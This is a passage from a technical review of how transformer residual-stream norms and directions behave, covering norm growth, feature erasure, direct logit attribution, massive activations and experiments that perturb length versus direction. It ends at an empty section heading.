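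Figliolia and Millidge also built a network without this resistance. It stores the direction and norm of each state separately, discards the parallel part of every update, and scales the rest in proportion to the current norm. They compared it with standard transformers of 18 to 40 layers, all trained on 50 billion tokens. The new design had a lower training loss at every depth, and the gap grew substantially with depth. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, it scored 51.7 percent against the standard transformer's 50.8 at 18 layers, and 53.4 against 51.5 at 40. The design also adds a learned gate to each update, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from removing the resistance.

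Resistance may also help by keeping tokens distinct through more layers. In the model that Karagodin and colleagues analyse, attention pulls the tokens towards a single direction, which would erase the differences between them. Post-norm tokens close the remaining gap exponentially fast, whereas pre-norm tokens slow down as their norms grow. The analysis leaves out MLP blocks and replaces the attention weights with identity matrices, so it explains a mechanism but does not predict how a trained model behaves.

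### Erasing a feature and diluting it

A feature's normalized level can fall because a block erases the feature by adding its negative to the state, which lowers its raw level too. It can also fall because other updates lengthen the state, which dilutes the feature without changing its raw level.

If the norm grows by 5 percent per layer, an untouched feature loses 77 percent of its normalized level over 30 layers. Every other untouched feature at that token loses the same fraction, so this dilution doesn't change their levels relative to one another. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the Kimi team uses "dilution" in a related sense, for the shrinking share of each layer in the growing sum.

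Erasure is more selective than dilution and takes a much shorter write. Suppose "French" has a raw level of 8 in a state of norm 640. Writing about −4 along its direction halves the normalized level. Blocks would have to add a vector of length about 1,100, at right angles to both the state and the feature, to halve it by dilution.

Erasing a feature is difficult because a block must cancel the feature's raw level but receives only its normalized level. In a state with 1,024 entries, a raw level of 8 at norm 640 and a raw level of 0.8 at norm 64 both normalize to 0.4. A block that responds to 0.4 by writing −8 clears the feature in the first state but leaves −7.2 in the second, a strong signal with the wrong sign.

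The LessWrong post *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution memory* describes how erasure could free up space in the residual stream, an idea it credits to Elhage and colleagues. One component writes a direction, later components use it, and a clean-up component then writes its negative so the rest of the model can reuse the direction.

### Deep Delta Learning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, designed an architecture around this difficulty. They observe that addition can only accumulate, so a block that revises a feature must infer its current level and write the difference. In their design, the network does this subtraction. The block's usual output supplies only a direction k of length 1. Two small extra branches supply a target v and a gate β between 0 and 2, and the update rule is

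h′ = h + β(v − k · h)k

The product k · h is the raw level along k. If it is 8 and the target is 1, a gate of 1 adds −7 and sets the level to 1. A gate of 0.5 moves it halfway, to 4.5, and a gate of 0 skips the block. Levels along directions orthogonal to k don't change. Because the rule uses the unnormalized state, raw levels directly affect the next write, unlike in an ordinary pre-norm transformer.

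Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 124 and 354 million parameters on 49 billion tokens each. They also tried a wider stream that holds four values where the usual stream holds one.

| Update rule | Validation loss, smaller model | Validation loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 2.854 | 2.605 |
| Delta rule, usual stream | 2.848 | 2.604 |
| Delta rule, four values per entry | 2.833 | 2.576 |

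The wider version also raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 0.7 and 1.2 points, but training was more than 20 percent slower. Each configuration had only one training run, so the difference of 0.001 in the larger model could be chance.

To test whether the subtraction matters, Zhang and colleagues removed k · h from the rule and retrained the smaller models. The loss rose from 2.848 to 2.861 with the usual stream and from 2.833 to 2.841 with the wider one. The subtraction therefore helps within this design, but in the wider model it accounts for only 0.008 of the total improvement of 0.021, with the rest coming from the other changes. The version without subtraction is also more restricted than ordinary addition, because it cannot write a vector longer than 8.

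### Four readings of one feature

Suppose the first coordinate in the earlier example represents "French", so d is (1, 0, 0), and three blocks write in turn. Block A writes (3, 4, 20), as before. Block B writes (0, 0, 16), which has no French component. Block C erases the feature by writing (−9, 0, 0). The state starts at (6, 8, 0) and becomes (9, 12, 20) after A, (9, 12, 36) after B and (0, 12, 36) after C.

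| Reading | Formula | Start | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw level | d · h′ | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Normalized level ÷ √n | d · h′ / ‖h′‖ | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Update | d · Δ | – | +3 | 0 | −9 |
| Update relative to the state | d · Δ / ‖h‖ | – | +0.30 | 0 | −0.23 |

The raw level is useful for tracking what the blocks add to the state. It changes only when a block writes along the feature, and it is the amount that block C had to cancel. But no block receives the raw level as input, and its unit is arbitrary.

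The next block receives the normalized level, so that level is the best guide to the feature's immediate effect. But it can mislead someone looking for causes. It drops by more than a third at block B, even though that block computes nothing about French.

Only the updates show that block A strengthened the feature, B ignored it and C removed it. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) make this case for updates in *Delta Attention Residuals*, arguing that neighbouring accumulated states are largely copies of each other. They built models in which each layer assigns learned weights to earlier vectors. When those vectors were accumulated states, the largest weight in the deep layers of a 28-layer model fell to about 0.2, close to an even spread. With updates, it stayed near 0.6. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 17.4 with ordinary addition, 18.6 with weighted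 states and 16.0 with weighted updates.

However, the two designs also differ in that the version with updates adds its selection to the stream, while the version with states replaces the stream. Luo and colleagues also present the version with states as a reconstruction of Attention Residuals, whereas *Depth Memory* describes that method as already selecting among updates. The results therefore support letting layers select from updates, but they are weak evidence about how to interpret an ordinary transformer, where later blocks receive only the accumulated state. If the state is 6 and block A adds 3, later blocks receive a single level based on 9 and cannot separate A's share.

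The relative update divides the write along d by the norm of the state before the write. It makes complete erasure easy to recognize, because its value is then exactly minus the normalized level before the write, as in block C. However, it ignores changes in the norm. At block A it is +0.30 although the normalized level fell by 0.24, because the norm grew from 10 to 25. When an update is short compared with the state, d · Δ⊥/‖h‖ gives the change in the normalized level almost exactly, because it leaves out the part of the update parallel to the state.

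Csordás and colleagues compare whole vectors in a similar way, using the cosine between an update and the state it is added to. They read a positive cosine as strengthening existing features, a negative one as erasing them, and zero as writing something new. They caution that features may overlap and that one update can do several of these things at once. Block A's update has a cosine of 0.24, which suggests strengthening, but its component in a new direction, perpendicular to the state, is nearly as long as the whole update.

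### Direct logit attribution

Researchers use direct logit attribution to study which components produced a particular prediction. It divides an output logit among everything added to the residual stream. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as an extension of the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state to see which tokens already score highest.

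For a model with RMSNorm, let w be a token's unembedding row multiplied entry by entry by the final gain, and let ρ be the root mean square of the final state. Then

logit = (w · e)/ρ + (w · u₁)/ρ + … + (w · u_K)/ρ

where K is the number of updates. Each term is the direct contribution of one component. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the same formula to split the difference between the logits of two possible answers. For LayerNorm, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) holds the standard deviation at the value it had when the model ran. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) leaves normalization out of its decomposition.

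The terms add up exactly because they share the divisor ρ. But ρ depends on every component, so treating it as a constant is an approximation, known as frozen normalization. Removing each component separately and recomputing ρ each time would give effects that do not generally add up to the logit.

If the network ended after block A and w were the French direction, the logit would be 9/25 = 0.36, leaving out the constant √n. Direct logit attribution would credit 6/25 = 0.24 to the earlier state and 3/25 = 0.12 to block A. But without block A the logit would be 6/10 = 0.60, so the method gives the block a positive score even though it lowers the logit by 0.24. An accurate total therefore does not guarantee that the shares are right. In one example in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the contributions summed to within 0.04 of an exact logit difference of 4.31, but this does not test the individual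 contributions.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, ran into the same problem with a video classifier that uses recurrent layers instead of attention but whose output also depends on a normalized stream. The frozen split gives credit to a write that only rescales the stream, even though such a write cannot change the logit. They therefore measured how much the normalized logit changes as each block's update joins the stream. These changes also sum exactly to the difference between the last normalized logit and the first. Block A would get −0.24 by this method.

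On two video datasets, their method ranked the parts of a video that mattered to the prediction somewhat better than the frozen split did, scoring 0.452 against 0.414 on one and 0.390 against 0.373 on the other. Its disadvantage is that a block's share depends on when the block's update is added, because the same update changes the logit more while the residual stream's norm is small. The frozen split gives an update the same share wherever it comes in the sum.

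Direct logit attribution also measures only what a component writes directly to the output. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* notes that it credits the last component to write a piece of information, not the source. It can also assign shares for a feature that has been erased. If the network ended after block C, the method would give A a positive share and C a large negative one, although the feature they wrote to would contribute nothing to the logit.

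## Measurements of norms and updates in trained models

In most trained models, the norm of the residual stream grows as blocks add to it. In a 2023 post on an AI alignment forum, two researchers reported running dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm at a typical token grew by about 4.5 percent per layer, or almost fivefold in total. They left the start-of-text token out of their averages because its norm rose sharply in the first few layers.

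Each block receives an input of fixed length, so longer outputs in later layers must come from larger weights or from some other property of the normalized input, such as the number of features it contains. The evidence mostly pointed to larger weights. In the attention blocks, the matrices that turn inputs into outputs grew at about the same rate as the outputs. When the researchers fed random vectors of fixed length to the MLP blocks, the outputs grew at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43. But these outputs were much longer than those from real states, and no single MLP weight matrix grew at the expected rate. Instead, the share of active neurons rose between layers 5 and 20.

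Their preferred explanation was overshadowing. A block can't easily erase a feature exactly if it can't measure the feature's raw level. But if each layer writes 4.5 percent more than the last, old features become a smaller share of the total without any block measuring them. This also weakens the features that later layers need. The researchers suggested that a few circuits might re-amplify the useful ones, and said they were only guessing about why the norm grows.

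Readers questioned the explanation in the comments. One thought the causation might be reversed, with later layers learning large weights because the residual stream already has a large norm. Readers also discussed vanishing gradients, but one of the researchers replied that these affect post-norm models, and GPT-2 is pre-norm. Another reader suspected that a state with a larger norm has room for a larger number of nearly perpendicular features, and proposed training models with more attention heads to see whether their norms grew faster.

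One result in the post is harder to explain by overshadowing. In some models from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the norm fell over part of the network, which should be difficult if blocks can't cancel what is already in the stream. The researchers suggested that these models predict the normalization divisor well enough to erase features after all.

### Growth in newer models

The norm also grows in newer models, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that, over the layers it analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small (1.11 per layer), 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B (1.08 per layer) and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base (1.33 per layer). No single rate describes a whole network, because at 33 percent per layer the norm in Qwen3-8B-Base would grow 4.4-fold in about five of its 36 layers.

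Researchers disagree about whether the growth is useful. Srivastava and Kanan argue that it encodes depth, and that the network learns to express this code through its RMSNorm gains. Their design strengthens the effect by scaling down each block's input and scaling up its output. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the stream's variance to between 4 and 100 times its usual value. The design also improved image classifiers' accuracy by up to 0.9 points.

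Figliolia and Millidge instead shortened the residual stream. In one comparison, the stream in their network, which stores norms separately, was about 120 times shorter than a standard transformer's, and their design also lowered the training loss. Both this design and the one that lengthened the stream helped, so a long stream is not in itself a sign of useful computation. Growth in the stream's length also doesn't show that a network keeps track of depth, because any quantity that rises steadily from layer to layer would identify the layer.

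### The size of an update relative to the state

Gahtan and colleagues measured the ratio of the length of each layer's update to the length of the state it produces. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through each model, averaged the states over the tokens in each passage, and took the mean ratio across layers. The last column below gives the ratio that addition alone would produce in Figliolia and Millidge's neutral case, where each layer adds one perpendicular update of equal length. This ratio is the average of 1/√(1 + l) over layers l = 1 to L.

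| Model | Layers | Measured ratio | Equal perpendicular updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The measured ratio falls from 0.54 at 12 layers to 0.18 at 64. Addition alone would lower it from 0.41 to 0.21, which can explain much of the decline without reference to what the layers have learned. The six models also differ in width, training data and design (the two OLMo 2 models normalize their blocks' outputs), so the table doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

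An average over layers also hides differences between early and late layers. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contribute much less to the stream than layers in the first half. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found the same decline in most models from five model families, using a task that required inferring family relationships from short stories. The first few layers and the last one were exceptions, with updates so large that the paper's plots omit them to keep the others visible.

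A short update can still have a large effect on later blocks. Suppose a state with 1,024 entries has a norm of 640, and a layer adds 20 along a feature direction in which the state had no component. The update is only 3 percent as long as the state and turns it by less than 2 degrees. But it raises the feature's normalized level from 0 to 1.0, which is enough to activate a neuron with a threshold of 0.5. The ratio of update norm to state norm can miss this effect because it covers the whole vector, and a later block may read only one direction.

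### Angles between updates and states

The growth rate in GPT-2 XL limits the possible angle between a layer's update and the state it is added to. To lengthen the state by 4.5 percent, the update must be 4.5 percent as long as the state if it points in the same direction, and about 30 percent as long if it is perpendicular. In the study that measured this growth, the updates were too short to explain it if they were unrelated to the state. They must therefore point partly along it.

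He and colleagues found that updates had substantial parts parallel to the state in two Qwen3 models, measured at three layers each during text generation. Curth and colleagues, however, report that in most models, updates are nearly perpendicular to the state in the middle layers and align with it more closely in later layers. Only Phi-1, a small model from Microsoft, seemed to show the reverse.

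These findings conflict less than they seem to. An update with a cosine of 0.2 is nearly perpendicular to the state, at 78 degrees, but its parallel part is still a fifth as long as the whole update. By comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The alignment in late layers also makes the small updates there less effective at changing the state's direction.

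Csordás and colleagues found that neighbouring states often had cosine similarities close to 1. They attributed this to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to point in similar directions, though adding each update to the previous state also makes neighbouring states similar on its own. Gahtan and colleagues measured the similarity using effective depth, which ranges from 1, when all of a network's states are alike, to the number of layers, when they are all unrelated. Even if every update is equally large and unrelated to the others, the effective depth of the accumulated states stays below 2.

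Fifteen of the sixteen models they tested scored 20 to 44 percent below that reference value, mainly because real updates resemble one another. Networks with random weights scored in the same range. Gahtan and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a model with similar states has idle layers.

In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (April 2026), Yoo tested how much of an update one can predict from a token's own state. For each state, Yoo found 64 similar states at the same layer, fitted a simple map from those states to their values one layer later, and applied the map to the original state. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the predicted update pointed in almost the same direction as the real one. The part of the real update that the map missed often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the predicted update. Yoo measured these angles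 against the predicted update, so they do not show how far a layer turns the state.

Yoo then replaced the real state with the predicted one and let the model finish its calculation. Larger prediction errors tended to come with larger changes in the output. The rank correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the computation that matters most is concentrated in the part the map misses. But a larger error of any kind would tend to disturb the output more, so supporting this conclusion would require a comparison with random errors of the same length.

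### Massive activations

In many models, a few large coordinates account for most of the norm. Researchers had noticed unusually large coordinates in GPT-2 by 2021. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, counted the coordinates that ever exceeded 6 in absolute value over a batch of 128 texts, and found more of them in deeper layers. The fixed threshold may explain part of this increase, because more values exceed it as the norm of the residual stream grows.

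Sun and colleagues (2024) called the most extreme cases massive activations, defined as activations with an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) summarizes the main findings: the large values occupy a few fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters, and hardly change from one text to another. Sun and colleagues also found that setting just the largest few to zero made a model collapse.

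Models differ widely in how far these values lengthen the first token. Gahtan and colleagues found that its norm peaked at 310 times that of other tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 times in Mistral-7B, in both cases at layer 2. The peak was 11 times in Gemma-3-12B and only 1.5 times in the two larger OLMo 2 models. A single token can therefore distort an average. In a 512-token passage where one token has norm 310 and the rest have norm 1, the mean norm is 1.6, which describes none of the tokens. (The squared error in a sparse autoencoder's training gives such a token even more weight.)

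In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of these values in Qwen3-4B. Up to layer 6, the first token looked much like the others. At layer 7, its state was large in coordinates where the RMSNorm gains before the MLP block are also large, so its normalized copy was longer than those of the other tokens. The MLP block amplified it much further and added the result to the residual stream. In the models they examined, the values at this layer rose by a factor of several hundred.

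Later layers carried the large values forward. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's norm and direction stayed nearly constant through the middle layers and across different texts. An update of a given size changes a state with such a large norm proportionally less, which helps to explain this.

Attention sinks appear in the layer after the jump. The weights that an attention head assigns to tokens must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. It often puts most of it on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. A nearly constant state suits this role because the head copies roughly the same vector regardless of the text.

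### How they develop during training

McClendon and colleagues followed massive activations through training, using their own small models and about 150 saved checkpoints from each of several Pythia models. Chance appears to determine which coordinates become massive. In three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, the sets of the three largest coordinates at the sink token did not overlap. Within one run, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the token's squared norm grew from 55 to 99 percent.

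Weight decay limits the growth. When McClendon and colleagues switched it off near the peak, the typical size of the token's coordinates kept rising, whereas with weight decay it fell by 11 percent even at a constant learning rate. Across several settings, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve it. The optimizer, AdamW, counteracts the decay by magnifying small but persistent gradients.

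The same experiments show how a relative measure can mislead. At one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, the largest coordinate peaked around step 20,000 and then shrank, but its ratio to the median kept rising, to about 400, because the median was shrinking faster. Judged by the ratio alone, the massive activation would have seemed to be still growing.

The largest coordinate also does not necessarily account for most of the attention to the sink. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410M, removing any one of the top three coordinates lowered the share of attention going to the sink by at most 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, well over the sum of the separate effects. The coordinates can apparently compensate for one another, so we can't tell how much the model relies on the group from the size of one coordinate or the effect of removing it alone.

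### Why size matters for gradients

McClendon and colleagues argue that the length of a state is nearly free in the forward pass, when the model computes its output, but matters in the backward pass, when training works out how to adjust the weights. Multiply a state by 10, and its normalized copy stays the same. A fixed nudge to the state now moves the copy only a tenth as far, so the gradient that reaches the state through the normalization step is also a tenth as large. For RMSNorm,

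‖gradient at h‖ ≤ max|gᵢ| · ‖gradient at Norm(h)‖ / RMS(h)

where the gᵢ are the gains.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), whose work McClendon and colleagues build on, apply this to the sink token. Many later tokens attend to it, so it receives gradients from all of them, and a state with a large norm keeps their total small. When Chen, Lin and Yao weakened the gradients that flow back through the value vectors, massive activations shrank but attention sinks remained. This supports the idea that massive activations develop partly because they limit gradients.

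McClendon and colleagues tested the formula by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever coordinate they removed. This suggests the gradient depends on the state's overall length, not on any particular coordinate. But removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent, so the test covers a narrow range.

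Scaling up the whole state vector barely changes the next block's normalized input, but it makes every later update change the state's direction less. A massive activation enlarges only a few coordinates, so it also changes the direction itself. When three coordinates hold 99 percent of the squared norm, the others together have a norm one tenth that of the whole vector, and their normalized levels (before the gains) are correspondingly small. This would destroy most of the information at an ordinary token, but little is lost at a first token that carries almost none.

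### A protected channel for the answer

Researchers still disagree about whether models need massive activations. Some regard them as a by-product of the architecture, partly because changes to normalization or attention can shrink them with little loss of performance. Others think they serve a purpose, such as supporting attention sinks or controlling gradients.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested one version of the by-product view, that massive activations arise because an ordinary residual stream has two conflicting roles. It serves as working memory and as the vector from which the model computes its predictions. If this view is right, separating the roles should remove massive activations from the vector used for prediction. Vemula gave each token a working stream, which blocks could write to and erase from, and a protected stream, which they could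 only add to. By the end of training, the model computed its predictions from the protected stream alone.

Large coordinates still appeared in the protected stream. The table shows results for models with 290 million parameters. Start-token concentration is the size of the leading coordinate at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

| Stream | Largest coordinate ÷ median | Start-token concentration | Share of layers where the same coordinate leads |
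|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Working stream | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Protected stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |

The large coordinate in the protected stream was smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. Making the penalty on writing to the protected stream six times stronger concentrated the coordinate further. Models with 160 million parameters gave a similar result. Models of the same size all predicted text about equally well. Vemula concludes that massive activations probably serve a function but does not identify it.

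The result counts against the idea that a separate answer channel is enough to remove the large values, but it is weaker evidence that the answer channel needs them. Each block adds a learned projection of the working stream to the protected one, and this projection starts out as an exact copy. The leading coordinate was number 22 in both streams, so the large value in the protected stream may have come from the working stream. The standard model is also an imperfect comparison, because its concentration was 1.01, meaning its leading coordinate was about the same size at the first token as elsewhere. Vemula trained each configuration only once. Training with a projection that cannot pass on coordinate 22 would show whether the protected stream develops a large value of its own.

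## Experiments that change length or direction separately

Measurements can show how much the norm of the residual stream varies, but not whether a model's predictions depend on it. To test this, researchers change either the norm or the direction of a state while the model is running, hold the other fixed, and compare the effects on the output.

### Matching the two changes

Comparing a change in length with a change in direction can mislead if one change is larger than the other. Doubling a state of norm 20 moves it by a distance of 20, while turning it by 1 degree moves it by 0.35. If the doubling did more damage, that might be because the change was 57 times as large.

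Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, made both changes move the state by the same distance δ. Multiplying a state h by α moves it by |1 − α| · ‖h‖, and turning it by an angle θ moves it by ‖h‖ · √(2(1 − cos θ)). Setting both distances equal to δ gives

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

If a state has norm 20 and δ is 5, rescaling multiplies its length by 0.75 or 1.25, and rotation turns it by about 14 degrees.

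The experiments mainly used Pythia-410M, a 24-layer LayerNorm model whose states have norms of about 15 to 25 in the middle layers. They changed the state of every token at each of layers 8 to 15. Rescaling lengthened or shortened the states at random, and rotation turned them towards a random direction. One test measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which was 4.107 for the unchanged model. Another used 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs" to check whether the model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. The unchanged model did so for 89.5 percent of the pairs.

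| Displacement δ | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Agreement accuracy, rescaling | Agreement accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. The ratio fell to 5.4 at a displacement of 5 and 2.2 at 10. Part of this fall is a ceiling effect. At a displacement of 10, the rotated model's loss was already above the roughly 10.8 that a model would have if it gave each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability.

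Rescaling hurt subject-verb agreement more than rotation did, the reverse of their effects on loss. At a displacement of 5, rescaling lowered accuracy by 20.4 points and rotation by only 1.6, even though the same rotation had nearly doubled the loss. The loss covers every token, while the agreement test compares two nearly identical sentences, so damage that affects both sentences equally cancels out.

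Vardhan and Teja suggest that agreement suffers because the norm encodes a word's place in the grammatical structure of its sentence. They found a correlation of 0.14 between a state's norm and its word's depth in the parse tree, so depth accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in norm. Rescaling weakened this correlation by 75 percent and rotation by 11 percent. But random changes to the norm will weaken any correlation with the norm, whether or not the model uses it.

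### Where the harm from rescaling comes from

Vardhan and Teja then tried to repair the damage. They ran the unchanged model, saved the outputs of its attention blocks, and substituted these outputs during a run with the changes in place. They did the same with the outputs of LayerNorm in layers 8 to 15.

| Repair (displacement 5) | Share of rotation damage recovered | Share of rescaling damage recovered |
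|---|---|---|
| Original attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Original LayerNorm outputs | 13.7% | 29.9% |

They conclude that direction mainly determines where attention goes, while length adjusts the intensity of processing through LayerNorm. The attention result did not hold in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm. In that model, the repair recovered 34.4 percent of the damage from rescaling but only 27.0 percent of the damage from rotation.

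Rescaling a state doesn't isolate the effect of its length on later blocks. The next block receives the same input after layer normalization, so it adds the same update, but that update turns a longer state less and a shorter one more. The following block therefore receives an input with a different direction.

Rescaling at eight layers compounds the effect. Content in the stream before layer 8 goes through all eight rescalings, while an update written at layer 14 goes through only one or two. Four factors of 1.25 and four of 0.75 multiply to 0.77, so even an equal number of increases and decreases would leave the early content with about three quarters of its normal weight.

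The LayerNorm repair is consistent with this explanation. It gave every attention and MLP block in layers 8 to 15 its original input, so each block wrote its original update, yet 70 percent of the damage from rescaling remained. Since the blocks' updates were unchanged, the remaining damage must come from adding them to states of the wrong length. Even the 30 percent that the repair recovered suggests a change in direction, because LayerNorm's outputs could differ from the originals only if the states no longer pointed the same way.

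Halving an update has a similar effect to doubling the state it is added to. *TAPIOCA* (2026) reports an experiment that multiplied one layer's update by a factor between 0 and 1 and left the rest of the model unchanged. Shrinking the update improved accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. The size of an update relative to the state can therefore affect accuracy, even though no block receives the state's length as input.

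The two changes in Pythia-410M also came to differ in size. Eight unrelated displacements of 5 would add up to about 14. After layer 15, the rescaled states were close to that, at 12.7 from the originals, but the rotated states were 35.9 away because the blocks had produced different updates from the rotated inputs. From layer 15 to the last layer, with no further intervention, both distances roughly tripled. The blocks thus responded differently to the two changes mainly while the experimenters were making them, as one would expect if a change in length at first has no effect on what the blocks compute and only later becomes a change in direction.

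### Exchanging norms and directions between tokens

Random changes may produce states that a model never encounters, so Naihin and Stambler (2026) used natural values in *Size Doesn't Matter* to support their case for sparse autoencoders that score features mainly by angle. They took 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts in Qwen3-8B, which uses RMSNorm. In one condition, they gave a token its partner's norm and kept its direction. In the other, they gave it its partner's direction and kept its norm. They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the model's original output probabilities and the changed ones.

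Exchanging directions shifted the output 219 times as much as exchanging norms. Across layers 9, 18 and 27, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560 and grew with depth.

These ratios compare changes of different sizes. If two states have norms of 20 and 22 and are at right angles, exchanging norms moves the first state by 2, and exchanging directions moves it by 28, 14 times as far. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the difference in size alone could produce a ratio of about 200, although a displacement of 28 is too large for this rule to hold exactly. The exchange shows that differences in direction between tokens in the same layer affect the output much more than their differences in norm do, but not that the model is 219 times as sensitive to direction.

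Another of their tests is better for comparing sensitivity. They either replaced a token's direction with a random one or multiplied its norm by a factor between 0.5 and 5. A random direction is almost at right angles to the original, so replacing the direction moves the state by about 1.4 times its norm, while multiplying the norm by five moves it by four times its norm. The random direction did 2.2 times as much damage as the length changes at layer 9, 3.5 times as much at layer 18 and 11.6 times as much at layer 27, even though some of the length changes were larger.

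RMSNorm removes the stream's overall scale completely each time a block reads it, at layer 9 as much as at layer 27. This conflicts with Naihin and Stambler's suggestion that RMSNorm progressively erases length with depth. They also give a better explanation, that a change made late in the network leaves fewer updates through which length could alter direction. After the last update, stretching the state would not change the output, because the final normalization would remove the difference.

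Another late intervention fits this explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes experiments on prompts that ask for an answer without written reasoning. Turning a prompt's last state towards a direction associated with successful answers raised accuracy from 54 to 85 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 56 to 86 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. When the experimenters instead inserted the target state, at between half and four times its usual norm, accuracy stayed between 83 and 87 percent. They did this at layer 29 of 32 in Llama and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen. The same eightfold range of lengths would probably have affected accuracy more at an earlier layer.

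### A conflicting result in TinyLlama

Vardhan and Teja also tested TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, and found the opposite of their Pythia result. At small displacements, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. They suspect the type of normalization explains the reversal, and limit their claims to models with LayerNorm.

RMSNorm alone is unlikely to be the cause. Like LayerNorm, it discards overall scale, and the Qwen and Llama models in the later experiments were much more sensitive to direction than to length even though they also use RMSNorm. However, those experiments changed one token at one layer, while Vardhan and Teja changed every token at several layers, which gave rescaling more chances to change the balance between old content and new updates.

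The choice of displacement may also matter. A displacement of 2 is the same size for rotation and rescaling within one model, but it is a different fraction of the state's norm in different models. Naihin and Stambler report average norms of about 6 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B, and 58 at layer 9 and 407 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, so a displacement of 2 ranges from about a third of the norm to half a percent. If TinyLlama's states are short, rescaling may come close to erasing some of them. Shortening a state of norm 2.5 by 2 leaves a norm of 0.5, which makes the next update five times as large relative to the state. Repeating the experiment with displacements set as a fraction of each state's norm would show whether this explains the result.

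### Scrambling or halving most of the state

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran a larger test on ten instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow instructions) from six families. Guda set aside the direction of the token each model was about to predict and a few directions in which the prompts differed most. The rest of the state covers more than 99 percent of the dimensions. About an eighth of the way through the network, Guda either scrambled this part or halved its length. Scrambling shuffled its coordinates and flipped their signs at random, which preserves its length but destroys its direction.

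| Effect | Scrambled | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in next-token probabilities (KL divergence, in nats) | 2.846 | 0.047 |
| Responses identical to the original | 6.1% | 38.8% |
| Responses that differ from the first token | 64.8% | 12.4% |

Scrambling changed more responses than halving in all ten models. It also did so when Guda repeated the test about 70 percent of the way through the network. Most of the changed responses were still coherent continuations.

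These two changes also differ in size. Scrambling moves this part of the state by about 1.4 times its norm and halving moves it by 0.5 times, so scrambling moves it 2.8 times as far. If the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, this difference would produce a ratio of about 8, well below the 60 that Guda found. Direction probably matters more than length here even after allowing for size, although that relationship is only a rough guide for changes this large.

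Halving turns the state slightly as well as shortening it, because the directions that Guda set aside keep their full size and their share of the state doubles. It also makes later updates larger relative to the state. Either effect could help explain why halving still altered 61 percent of the responses. A slight shift in probabilities can change one token, and every later token then depends on it.

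### Reading concepts without the norm

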